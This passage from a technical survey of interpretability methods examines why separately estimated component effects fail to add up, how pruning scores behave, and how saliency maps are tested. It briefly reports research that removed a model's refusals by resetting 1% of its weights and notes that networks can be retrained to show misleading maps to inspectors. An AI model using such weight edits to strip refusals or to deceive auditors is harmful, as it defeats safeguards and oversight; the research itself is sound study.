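Ernst and colleagues conclude that the modified gradient and the search both contribute consistently, but the table supports this only for the search. The modified gradient did clearly better than the ordinary one in two of the six rows and slightly worse in three. With several thousand neurons instead of 64, it did better in four of six. These accuracies measure the joint effect of all the changes, so a set of neurons can do poorly even if the estimate for each neuron is accurate on its own. When Ernst and colleagues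 changed neurons in pairs, the best strength differed between the two, but both versions without the search scaled all the changes by the same factor.

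## Do separately estimated effects add up when several parts are removed?

Ernst and colleagues scored neurons one at a time and then changed 64 of them together. Researchers also score parts individually and then intervene on many at once when they prune a network or cut it down to a circuit. The measured effects of single parts need not add up to the effect of changing those parts together, so even a perfect list of single effects can give the wrong answer for a group. This problem is easy to miss with first-order estimates, because the estimates for several parts add up exactly to the first-order estimate for changing all of them.

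Two small functions show this. Both parts, a and b, have the value 1, and removing a part sets it to 0.

| Metric | Remove a | Remove b | Sum | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| ab | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

If the output is the maximum of two parts that can replace each other, removing either one alone seems to have no effect, but removing both does. If the output is their product, it needs both parts, so adding their separate effects counts the same loss twice.

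A more accurate gradient wouldn't correct the sum for the product. The product's gradient with respect to each part is 1, so both single estimates are already exact, and they still add up to −2. The maximum has no gradient at a tie, because lowering a changes nothing while raising it raises the output. A program that splits the gradient equally between tied inputs estimates −0.5 for each part. Both estimates are wrong, but their sum happens to equal the joint effect.

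The missing piece is an off-diagonal term of the Hessian. For displacements d₁ and d₂, the quadratic part of the change in the metric is

½H₁₁d₁² + H₁₂d₁d₂ + ½H₂₂d₂².

The effect of removing one part includes that part's squared term, but H₁₂d₁d₂ appears only when both parts change. For the product, H₁₂ = 1, so the term is 1 × (−1) × (−1) = 1, which corrects the sum from −2 to −1. The function a + b − ab, which equals the maximum whenever each part is 0 or 1, has H₁₂ = −1, so the term lowers the sum from 0 to −1.

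Optimal Brain Surgeon uses these off-diagonal terms, but their number grows quickly. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs. Pairs also aren't always enough. For the product of three parts, the single effects sum to −3, the three pair terms add 3, and a term for all three together adds the remaining −1. According to *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), a complete causal account of n components requires 2ⁿ forward passes, one for every subset.

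### Later layers that compensate

Some parts of language models behave somewhat like the maximum. In the indirect-object circuit, Wang and colleagues found *backup name mover heads*, which do not normally copy the correct name to the output but start copying it when the researchers knock out the heads that usually do.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for such compensation in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named athlete plays. On each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer's attention heads with the same heads' output on other prompts, and recorded the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token. They also calculated how much each layer contributed directly to that logit before and after the replacement.

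For most prompts and layers, removing a layer's output did less damage than the loss of its direct contribution alone would have done. If later layers had depended on that output, the damage should have been at least as large. In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention heads of layer 20 contribute more. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. They also found that some late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's logit, lower it less when an attention layer promoting that token is removed. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

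A small calculation shows what 70% compensation does to a ranking. Let a be the output of a main head, with value 1, and let a backup contribute 0.7(1 − a), which is zero while the main head works. The metric is

M = a + 0.7(1 − a).

Removing the main head lowers M from 1 to 0.7. The gradient with respect to a is 0.3, so the first-order estimate of −0.3 is exact. Holding the backup at zero has no effect while the main head is intact, but removing both lowers M by 1, more than three times the sum of the single effects. The gradient and the single intervention agree, but each understates the joint effect. Dropping the gradient through the backup's layer, as GradDrop does, changes the estimate for the main head to −1.

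The result is different if the backup works like a switch that outputs 1 when a falls below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Near a = 1 the backup doesn't respond, so the gradient is 1 and the estimate is −1. Removing the main head triggers the backup, and the measured effect is 0. The gradient therefore gives a false positive for the single removal but correctly predicts the effect of removing both heads. A researcher who discarded the main head after testing it alone would lose that prediction.

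McGrath and colleagues found an approximately linear relation between a layer's direct effect and the compensation for its removal, which explained 92% of the variation at layer 23. But this relation holds across prompts, and many switches with different thresholds could also produce it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. They scaled what one layer adds to the residual stream from zero to twice its normal size, and measured how closely the next layer's addition pointed in the same or the opposite direction. The measure changed almost linearly over the whole range, which suggests a gradual response that a gradient would include.

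The main finding of that work is that in ordinary forward passes, with nothing removed, each layer in five of seven model families tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The cosine similarity between the two layers' additions averaged about −0.2, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions. When Patrawala and colleagues removed the earlier layer's addition entirely, the similarity turned positive, most strongly in early layers, so the next layer partly replaced what was missing. They caution that such extreme changes put the model in states that never occur in normal use, and that this replacement may be a separate form of self-repair.

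Researchers linearised a layer to find out which directions it reverses. If a change of one unit along some direction makes the layer add λ units along the same direction, 1 + λ units remain afterwards. Along the strongest directions in the previous layer's output, λ clustered near −1 and near 0.5. When λ is −1, the layer cancels the change completely along that direction, so the gradient reaching the previous layer's output is small unless the layer's response also adds something useful along other directions. A low gradient score for that output would be accurate, but it would reflect the layer's correction as much as the output itself.

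The general name for such compensation is *self-repair*, and it doesn't require a second component with the same function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces part of it to the final normalisation, the kind of compensation that GIM leaves out of its backward pass.

Wang and colleagues suspected that *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, teaches models to compensate for removed parts. The Chinchilla model also compensates but was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues warn that important components may be the ones most robust to removal, so a search that starts from single effects could miss them. They add that compensation is usually incomplete, so such a search still gets some signal.

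### Pruning before training

Adding up separately estimated effects gives the largest errors when researchers remove most of a network in one step. In *SNIP*, Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) proposed doing this before training. They attach a gate to every weight, as Mozer and Smolensky did for units, so the derivative with respect to the gate is the weight times its gradient. A weight's *connection sensitivity* is the absolute value of this derivative, divided by the sum of the absolute values for all weights. They compute all the scores from one batch of training examples, remove the lowest-scoring weights, and then train the network.

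The gradient of an untrained network is generally far from zero, so the score avoids the problem that makes first-order estimates useless at a minimum of the loss. But the score estimates the effect of deleting one weight while all the others stay, and the method may delete 99% of the weights. At such levels it can remove every weight in a layer. This failure, called *layer collapse*, leaves no path from input to output, so the network can't be trained.

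*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020) explains the failure with a conservation law. In a ReLU network without biases, the sum of weight times gradient is the same for every layer. Suppose one layer has 1,000 weights, another has 10, and each layer's scores sum to 1 and are divided equally among its weights. Each weight then scores 0.001 in the large layer and 0.1 in the small one, so keeping the top 10 of the 1,010 weights deletes the whole large layer. Keeping five weights in each layer would leave the network connected. Connection sensitivity uses the absolute values of these products, so its layer sums need not be equal, but it also tends to give lower average scores to larger layers.

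Recomputing the scores after each small round of deletions removes the imbalance. The two layers' scores have the same total, so the large layer's average score rises as it loses weights. When 500 weights remain in the large layer, its average has doubled relative to the small layer's. When 10 remain, as many as in the small layer, the averages are equal and further deletions fall on both layers.

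That paper's method, SynFlow, uses a score that makes this argument rigorous. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds in an input of all ones, and sums the outputs to get R. A weight's score is its absolute value times the gradient of R. This equals the product of the absolute weights along a path, summed over all paths through that weight. No score is negative, and every layer's scores sum to R. The last weight left in a layer therefore scores R, the highest score possible, and a procedure that rescores often enough will delete other weights first. SynFlow needs no training data, but its scores don't estimate anything about the loss.

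These scores extend the product example to whole networks. R is linear in each weight, so deleting one weight lowers R by exactly its score. In a ten-layer network, the scores sum to 10R, but deleting all the weights removes only R. The sum is ten times too large because it counts the loss of each path once per layer, since each path includes one weight from every layer.

### How far the ranking moves

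In trained language models, the ranking changes more gradually. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, removed attention heads and MLP channels from Llama models, scoring each by the sum of the absolute values of weight times gradient. They then rescored the remaining heads and channels in the pruned model on the same data. Within layers, the rank correlation between old and new scores was 0.95–0.98 after removing 10% of the heads and channels, and 0.69–0.77 after removing 50%. A score based on squared gradients showed the same pattern.

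Salim and colleagues suggest that this drift could explain why repeated pruning works better than pruning in one step. The drop is consistent with that, though part of it may come from the comparison. Only structures that survive pruning have two scores, and once half are removed, the survivors cover a narrower range of the original ranking, so the same shifts in score reorder more of them. Salim and colleagues also report that structures near the top and bottom of the ranking moved least. Some of that is unavoidable when they sort structures into five bands, because a structure in the top band can only move down, while one in the middle can move either way. Testing the explanation would require pruning the same model to the same final size in one step and in several.

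For a very small set of weights, one can measure the joint effect directly instead of assuming that the separate estimates add up. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, wanted to weaken a model's tendency to give up a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one. They computed the same signed score as Datta and colleagues on 512 responses in which the model had given in, so a high score predicts that zeroing the weight makes such a response less likely. They excluded the weights with the largest estimated effects on ordinary answers, zeroed the 1,000 highest-scoring weights that remained, and measured the joint effect.

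After pruning, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave in less often, including on a dataset and phrasings that Shapira and colleagues had not used to select the weights. Scores on general tests stayed close to the original. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices also left general performance largely unchanged. But the pruned models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, a behaviour they had not used to select the weights either.

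The selection was fairly stable. When the researchers repeated it with new examples, they got 70–85% of the same weights. When they selected for deference to reliable sources instead, they got about a third of them. The 1,000 estimates don't need to add up for these results to hold, because the researchers used them only to choose the set. The results also don't show how much any one of the weights matters, or whether a smaller set would have the same effect.

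### Circuits assembled from single scores

A circuit test removes far more than 1,000 weights. In MIB's circuit-localization track, a method ranks a model's components or edges, and the test measures the faithfulness of the top-ranked fraction at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100%. Faithfulness is the share of the gap between corrupted and clean performance that the fraction recovers. The main score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size.

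Arora and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this score. Small circuits contribute little to it because the circuit-size axis is linear from 0 to 100%. A random ranking scores about 0.25 because faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 between the last two sizes, 50% and 100%. Faithfulness also has no upper limit, since leaving out components that oppose the correct answer can push the logit difference far above the intact model's. If no circuit exceeded the intact model's logit difference, the area could not exceed 1. Their own method scored 5.6, which means that its circuits recovered on average 5.6 times that difference. The method is very good at finding components that favour the answer, but a model with such an exaggerated preference no longer reproduces the original behaviour.

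The area measures how well one ranking works on average over many prompts, so it can't show whether the same components matter on each prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures this by treating the top 10% of nodes on each of 1,000 examples per task as that example's circuit. A *task circuit* contains the nodes that appear in at least half of these circuits. The table gives the median share of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers.

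| Nodes | EAP-IG | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

We can learn little about any particular task from the high figures for heads and blocks. Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With relevance patching, the difference was 5.4 points. Much of the overlap between circuits comes from MLP blocks, which in Llama-3.2-3B are about 4% of the nodes but make up as much as 41% of a circuit. Removing such blocks together would probably damage almost any task, so a large joint effect doesn't show that the ranking has found the task's mechanism.

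Neuron circuits were much more task-specific. Removing a task's own neurons reduced performance on it far more than removing another task's neurons did, even though the neurons shared across examples made up only a small part of each example's circuit. Finer parts therefore separate tasks better, but no fixed list of neurons describes the circuits for most examples. This pattern could come from redundancy, with different neurons performing the same function on different prompts, or from noisy scores, and the overlap figures aren't enough to tell which.

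The choice of corrupted prompt is another source of variation, which *Beyond Patching* tries to eliminate. Its method averages the gradient of the loss with respect to a model's weights over several paraphrases of each prompt. Within each layer, it finds the few directions that account for most of the gradients' variation across prompts. It then scores each head or MLP matrix by its share of those directions and by how consistent the layer's gradients are. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the known circuit.

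Computing the scores doesn't require a corrupted prompt, although testing the resulting circuits does. The scores depend on raw weight gradients, so rescaling a head's value and output matrices can change where the head ranks without changing what the model computes.

### From gradient scores to learned ones

If scores for individual parts can't predict joint effects, one option is to learn the scores from interventions on several parts at once. Researchers working on *parameter decomposition*, the search for parts inside a network's weights, made this change within a few months.

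*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced *attribution-based parameter decomposition*. The method writes a trained network's weights as a sum of components, each as long as the full list of weights, and trains the components so that only a few are needed on any input. For each input, it multiplies every component by the gradient of the network's outputs with respect to the weights, which gives a first-order estimate of how much deleting that component would change the outputs. It keeps the components with the largest estimates, deletes the others, and trains the components so that the reduced network reproduces the original output. Other training terms keep the components simple and their sum equal to the original weights.

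Errors in the estimates directly affect this training. If two components can replace each other and both have small gradients, the method may delete both, and training then has to change the remaining components to compensate for the scoring error.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey dropped the gradient attributions in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). They thought the original method required too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings, including the number of components to keep. They also objected that gradient attributions are only first-order approximations and can poorly predict the effect of removing a component. Their version splits each weight matrix into simpler pieces and trains small networks to predict, for every input, how important each piece is on a scale from 0 to 1. A piece with importance g gets a random multiplier between g and 1, and training penalises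 any change in the output.

A piece can have an importance of 0 only if the output is preserved when that piece and all the others are randomly reduced together. In the example with max(a, b), giving both parts an importance of 0 would fail because the random multipliers would often shrink both at once. Giving one part an importance of 1 is enough to preserve the output. The tests covered small models with mostly known mechanisms, so they don't establish that the learned importances are correct in a large language model.

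Arora and colleagues apply a similar idea to ranking the components of full-size models. Each component has a score s, initially zero. At every training step, their method draws a random number k of components to keep and finds a constant c that makes the values σ(s + c) add up to k across all components. Each value is the share of a component's current output that stays, and the rest comes from the other prompt. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, the shares are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for k = 2. The method then runs the model on this mixture and adjusts the scores to improve the metric. Because the same scores are used for every k, they have to work for every circuit size, and each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

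Arora and colleagues prove that this method's first update follows displacement times gradient, minus a weighted average over components, with the model in its mixed state. Averaging the first step over k gives a form of integrated gradients. Later steps differ because they recalculate the gradient with the current mixture in place, so a component's score can rise when its substitute is mostly gone.

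On the benchmark's leaderboard, the learned edge ranking scored 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. In separate comparisons on the public test set, learned rankings also beat every other method tested, including exact single interventions, which have no approximation error. This fits the argument that joint effects matter, but the comparison is confounded because the training maximised the same logit difference that the benchmark measures. On a second measure, which gives small circuits more weight and counts only whether the correct answer still scores higher, the learned ranking was best for some kinds of component and slightly behind integrated gradients for others.

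The order of learned scores shows which part to keep next, given what is already in the circuit, but a score doesn't measure the size of a part's effect. For example, if the output is max(a, b) and the circuit has room for only one part, keeping a is as good as keeping b, so training may rank either far above the other by chance.

The same procedure works on weights. Arora and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which refuses harmful requests, with the base model it was trained from, and learned which rows of the weight matrices to reset to the base model's values. They then compared this method with a version of integrated gradients that samples random points on the path. Both methods changed 1% of the parameters.

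| Model | Compliance with harmful requests | Instruction following | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 2.6 | 74.7 | 81.0 |
| gradient ranking | 59.5 | 47.5 | 76.5 |
| learned ranking | 84.0 | 71.7 | 79.5 |

Both rankings found weights involved in refusal, but changing the gradient-ranked rows together also cost the model over a third of its instruction-following score.

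## Do input gradients show what a network relies on?

The circuit tests in the previous section evaluate a ranking by removing components and rerunning the model. Researchers often evaluated input gradients more casually, by displaying them as a picture and checking whether it looked reasonable.

A *saliency map* is a picture of the gradient's size at each pixel of an image. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made saliency maps for a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They took the gradient of the class score, the logit of one class, with respect to the pixels. If the score were a linear function of the image I, w · I + b, the size of each entry of w would be a natural measure of the corresponding pixel's importance. A deep network's score isn't linear, so they approximated it with its first-order Taylor expansion around the given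 image, in which w is the gradient. A colour pixel has three gradient entries, and the map shows the largest of their absolute values.

Simonyan and colleagues took a large gradient to mean that changing a pixel slightly would affect the score, which is correct for small changes. They expected these pixels to lie on the object. But a large gradient doesn't establish that the network relied on a pixel. Reliance is about how the score would change without the pixel, and that depends on how far removal would move the pixel's value as well as on the gradient. The map also discards the gradient's sign and shows only the largest magnitude across the color channels. If a pixel's gradient is 3 for red, −3 for green and 0 for blue, a small, equal brightening of red and green leaves the score unchanged, but the map shows 3.

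The maps helped to find objects. Simonyan and colleagues used the highest and lowest values in each map as the starting point for a colour-segmentation program, drew a box around the result and entered a localisation contest. Their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. Their entry from the previous year had an error of 50.0%, even though it was trained on images with marked objects and the new network was trained on images with only class labels.

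However, a localisation test checks whether a map finds the object, not whether it explains the network. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn that such tests confuse matching human annotations with matching the model's behaviour. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map highlights the water and fails the test.

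### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and compared each new map with the original. In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that stays the same in these tests can't help anyone find out what the network has learned.

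The table shows the effect of randomising the weights of a large network for photographs and smaller ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

| Method | How it works | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | derivative of the class score | map changes |
| GradCAM | weights the last convolutional layer's feature maps by their gradients | map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU | almost no change |
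| Guided GradCAM | multiplies the two previous maps | almost no change |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | multiply a gradient by the input or displacement | signs change, outline of the object remains |

Guided backpropagation produces sharper pictures than the plain gradient, but they resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explain how edges can appear without learning, using a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter across the image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to ReLUs that are on. In an evenly coloured region, the ReLUs are all on or all off, so the gradient is the same throughout. Near an edge, only some are on, so the gradient differs and the edge stands out for almost any weights.

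Multiplying by the input causes the mixed result in the last row. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are 0 and the rest are 1, and we multiply the image separately by two unrelated sets of random gradients centred on zero. Both products are zero at the same 80% of pixels, so the rank correlation between their absolute values is about 0.98. If we keep the signs, the correlation is 0. Adebayo and colleagues found the same difference in real networks. Sarpong and Commey list integrated gradients as passing the test, but it passes only if the comparison keeps the signs.

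Later work disputed how well the test's results generalize. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the images and the task. If each image contains a single object on an empty background, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper uses images that contain both a shape and a digit, and trains one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. A good map should highlight only the object that determines the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed this version, so the paper finds no reason to prefer either based on such checks.

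This reply is no defence of the maps that stayed the same after Adebayo and colleagues randomised all the weights, because on those images the maps contained no information about training. But it does undermine using one such test to accept or reject a method for every task.

Passing the weight-randomisation test is also weak evidence that a map shows what the network relies on. A map of random numbers computed from the weights would be useless, but it would pass because it would change with the weights. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), all the methods that leave the backward pass unmodified were sensitive to randomised weights. The paper also suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map may therefore change partly because of the added noise, not only because the network has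 lost what it learned.

### Removing pixels and retraining

A more direct test removes the highest-ranked pixels and measures how far accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, objected that images with missing pixels are unlike any the network was trained on. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But networks trained from scratch on images altered the same way reached 63.53%. Enough information therefore remained to classify most of the images, and most of the drop to 0.5% came from their unfamiliar appearance.

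The *remove and retrain* (ROAR) test replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels, as ranked by each method, in every training and test image, then trains five new networks on the result. A good ranking should lower the new networks' accuracy more than random removal does. On three datasets, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients were no better than random. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, did worse than a single gradient map.

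Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares each gradient before averaging, so positive and negative values can't cancel. The other, VarGrad, uses the variance of the gradients over the noisy copies. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so VarGrad gives every pixel a score of zero, even when the output depends on it heavily. A method can therefore do very well on this test without estimating the effect of removing a pixel.

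The main objection to retraining, raised in *GANMEX* (2020), is that the accuracy comes from a series of new networks, so it mostly indicates whether a method finds the key features of the dataset rather than which features the original network relies on. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated network is not the one that produced the map, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

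If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose a network recognises faces only by the left eye, and a map correctly highlights it. A new network trained on images without the left eye can learn to use the right eye and be just as accurate. The map then gets a poor score even though it was correct. Hooker and colleagues recognise this problem of redundant inputs and remove pixels in several stages, hoping to see accuracy fall sharply once the last copy of the information is gone.

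An experiment by Hooker and colleagues on artificial data shows that a model can rely on features that a retrained model doesn't need. They generated 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and removed the other 12 first. The original linear model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until the researchers started removing the four informative features. Hooker and colleagues conclude that testing without retraining is misleading. But every feature also contained a multiple of the same random number, so the original model could use the 12 uninformative features to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four. Its accuracy fell because it relied on those 12 features. A retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four informative features.

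*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. If a map selects exactly the pixels of a dog for removal, the network can still identify the dog from the shape of the hole.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a further bias, in favour of blurry maps. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels carry similar information. Removing the pixels that a blurry map ranks highest takes out whole patches, whereas the top pixels in a noisy map are scattered, so a new network can recover the missing information from their neighbours. Plain gradients tend to give noisy maps, so their poor results are only limited evidence that they misrepresent the original network.

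### Adding the same function to every class score

An argument by Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, concerns the metric itself. A classifier converts its class scores f₁, f₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function,

pᵢ = e^(fᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ).

Adding the same function g(x) of the input to every class score multiplies the softmax numerator and every term of the denominator by e^(g(x)), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same, but the gradient of each score changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g. Because g can be any differentiable function, the gradient of a class score at a given input can be any vector.

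Take an image with two pixels, both equal to 1, and a network with two classes. Let g = −2x₁ + 5x₂.

| | Original network | With g added |
|---|---|---|
| dog score | 2x₁ | 5x₂ |
| cat score | x₂ | −2x₁ + 6x₂ |
| probability of dog | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| gradient of dog score | (2, 0) | (0, 5) |
| gradient of dog score minus cat score | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| gradient of log-probability of dog | (0.54, −0.27) | (0.54, −0.27) |

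The original network's saliency map for "dog" highlights only the first pixel, and the other network's highlights only the second, although both networks always give the same answer with the same confidence.

The problem disappears if the metric is the difference between two class scores, because g cancels in the subtraction. A probability, a log-probability or the usual classification loss also avoids it. Most of the patching experiments in earlier sections used one of these metrics. A language model's logit for a single token has the same problem as a class score.

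Measuring the effect exactly doesn't help if the metric is a class score. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the dog score by 2 in the original network and by 0 in the other, but it lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.731 to 0.269 in both. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring changes in probability or accuracy, not in class scores, when testing by deleting pixels.

The loss gradient has weaknesses too. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a small, fast ripple in the loss can change its gradient greatly while barely changing the loss itself, as in the earlier sine example. They also note that the loss gradient is close to zero when the network is confident, so noise can dominate it. With two classes, the loss gradient equals the gradient of the score difference times −(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. At p = 0.999, it is a thousandth the size of the score-difference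 gradient, which doesn't shrink in this way.

The argument proves that a class-score gradient can be uninformative, but not that it is in ordinary networks. Maps from trained classifiers usually highlight recognisable objects. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret interpret each class score as the logarithm of a density, up to a constant, so that images with a high dog score are typical dog images according to the network. The gradient of the dog score then points towards more typical dogs. This gradient includes features that dogs share with cats, even though those features can't help the network distinguish the two classes.

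Srinivas and Fleuret tested the idea by training networks on small photographs in 100 classes, with penalties that made these implicit densities more or less like the real distribution of images. They then deleted the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured accuracy. The networks with more realistic densities lost the least accuracy, and those with less realistic densities lost the most. Greater robustness to missing pixels could also have explained this result, so Srinivas and Fleuret used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to delete from images given to one standard network. Gradients from the networks with more realistic densities identified dispensable pixels more accurately than the standard network's own gradients did.

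So a map can do well in a deletion test on one network even if it was computed from another. It may show which parts of an image matter for the task, and so which parts most good classifiers use, but show little about how the tested classifier differs from the rest.

### Changing the map but not the prediction

The class-score argument changes the network but not the image. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues that changes only the image. Both groups constructed tiny changes that almost preserve the prediction but alter gradient maps substantially.

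A small example with a ReLU shows why this is possible. Let

M = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

which is the larger of the two inputs. At (1.001, 1) the output is 1.001 and the gradient is (1, 0), so a map would highlight the first input. Lowering x₁ to 0.999 changes the output by only 0.001, but the gradient becomes (0, 1), and the map now highlights the second input. A large network has many units that can switch in this way.

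According to Srinivas and Fleuret, Heo and colleagues showed by experiment that someone who controls a network can retrain it to produce misleading maps without losing accuracy. An inspector who saw only the maps could then approve a network that relies on something forbidden.

In the small example, however, both gradients are correct. At (0.999, 1), a slight change to x₁ has no effect. The mistake is treating the gradient at one point as a description of the surrounding region. SmoothGrad makes the map more stable. The attacks also depend on a deliberate search, so they show that a map can be misleading, but not how often this happens by accident.

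### What completeness cannot guarantee

Some attribution methods avoid relying on one local slope by requiring completeness, which means that their scores add up to the whole change in the output from a baseline. Sarpong and Commey summarize an impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) as showing that no attribution method can be complete, linear and faithful to the model by a certain standard all at once. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model.

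For example, the one-input models M = x and M = 3x − 2x² both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so any complete method must give x a score of 1 in both cases. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 increases the first output by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.12, so nobody can tell from the scores which way the output will move.

The theorem applies to integrated gradients and Shapley values because both are complete and linear. Shapley values average a feature's effect over all possible orders of adding the features. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad or the effects of deleting one feature at a time, all of which the survey classifies as incomplete. In the example, the gradients at x = 1 are 1 and −1, which give the correct directions.

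The theorem doesn't cover the gradient, but the gradient can still be unreliable for other questions. Setting x to 0 lowers both outputs by 1. Multiplying each gradient by the displacement of −1 predicts a change of −1 for the first model, which is correct, and +1 for the second, which has the wrong sign. In this example, a complete score gives the effect of returning to the baseline, while the gradient gives the effect of small changes.

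The survey also cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues in which six attribution methods had median rank correlations below 0.5 with one another. Sarpong and Commey reply that methods with different baselines or different definitions of removal calculate different quantities, so their disagreement doesn't show that any of them has failed.

### Networks with known rules

With an ordinary trained network, a strange attribution map can mean that the method failed or that the network learned something strange. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues that addresses this by inserting known cue words into training texts, verifying that the trained model uses them, and checking whether attribution methods rank them near the top. But training still determines how the model uses the cue words and what else it combines them with.

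In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) remove this uncertainty by setting the weights by hand. They built 14 *graph neural networks*, which represent a molecule's atoms as points and its bonds as links, and pass information along the links. Each network detects one group of atoms, or *motif*. The networks made no errors on millions of real molecules, and their rules are known exactly. A good method should score the motif's atoms above all others.

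Matuszek and colleagues gave every network two alternative last steps. Both start from a number a for each atom, which is positive only if the motif is present there. One outputs the largest a in the molecule. The other outputs

1 − (product over atoms of ReLU(1 − a)),

which is 0 without the motif and 1 with it. The table shows how well each method separated motif atoms from the others, as an average AUROC over the 14 networks (0.5 is chance).

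| Method | Largest value | Bounded output |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient × input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.987 | 0.989 |

The gradient goes from nearly perfect to useless, although the network applies the same rule, because the output saturates. Once a reaches 1 for any atom, that atom's factor in the product is zero, and the output stays at 1 even if a rises further. (At exactly 1, where the slope jumps, standard software uses the slope of the flat side.) Every atom then has a gradient of zero, so the map is blank. With the other last step, the gradient flows only through the atom with the largest a, so if a molecule contains two copies of the motif, the map highlights only one.

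Integrated gradients recovers the motif, but its results can depend on how a network implements its rule. Matuszek and colleagues gave one network extra layers that passed redundant information between neighbouring atoms. The network's predictions stayed the same, but the share of molecules with a perfect ranking fell from 100% to 7.6%. The average AUROC was still 0.97, so the errors usually affected only a small part of the ranking.

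However, knowing the rule doesn't settle which scores are correct. Matuszek and colleagues count the atoms in every copy of the motif as relevant. In a molecule with two separate copies, deleting any one atom leaves the bounded output at 1. Measuring the effect of each deletion exactly would therefore give every atom a score of zero, which this benchmark would count as a failure. When there is only one copy, deleting a motif atom changes the output from 1 to 0, so the zero gradient misses a real effect.

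Matuszek and colleagues caution that their networks show this failure is possible but don't show how common it is in trained networks. They also advise against using the benchmark to rank methods. The bounded output is unusually flat, and a trained network whose metric is a difference between class scores might not saturate in the same way.

### Three causal readings of a score

Sarpong and Commey list three claims that they say have appeared in published applied work: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution score, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. In their view, standard attribution methods support none of these claims without strong assumptions about how the data arose.

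That seems too strict for the claim about one unit, which concerns only the model. Anyone can test it by raising the input by one unit and running the network again. A plain gradient is the first-order estimate of the resulting change. For M = 3x − 2x² at x = 1, the estimate is −1 and the measured change is −3, so the claim is wrong because the function curves, not because of anything in the data. For integrated gradients, the claim fails even in a linear model. With M = 5x, a baseline of 0 and an input of 3, the score is 15, but one more unit adds only 5.

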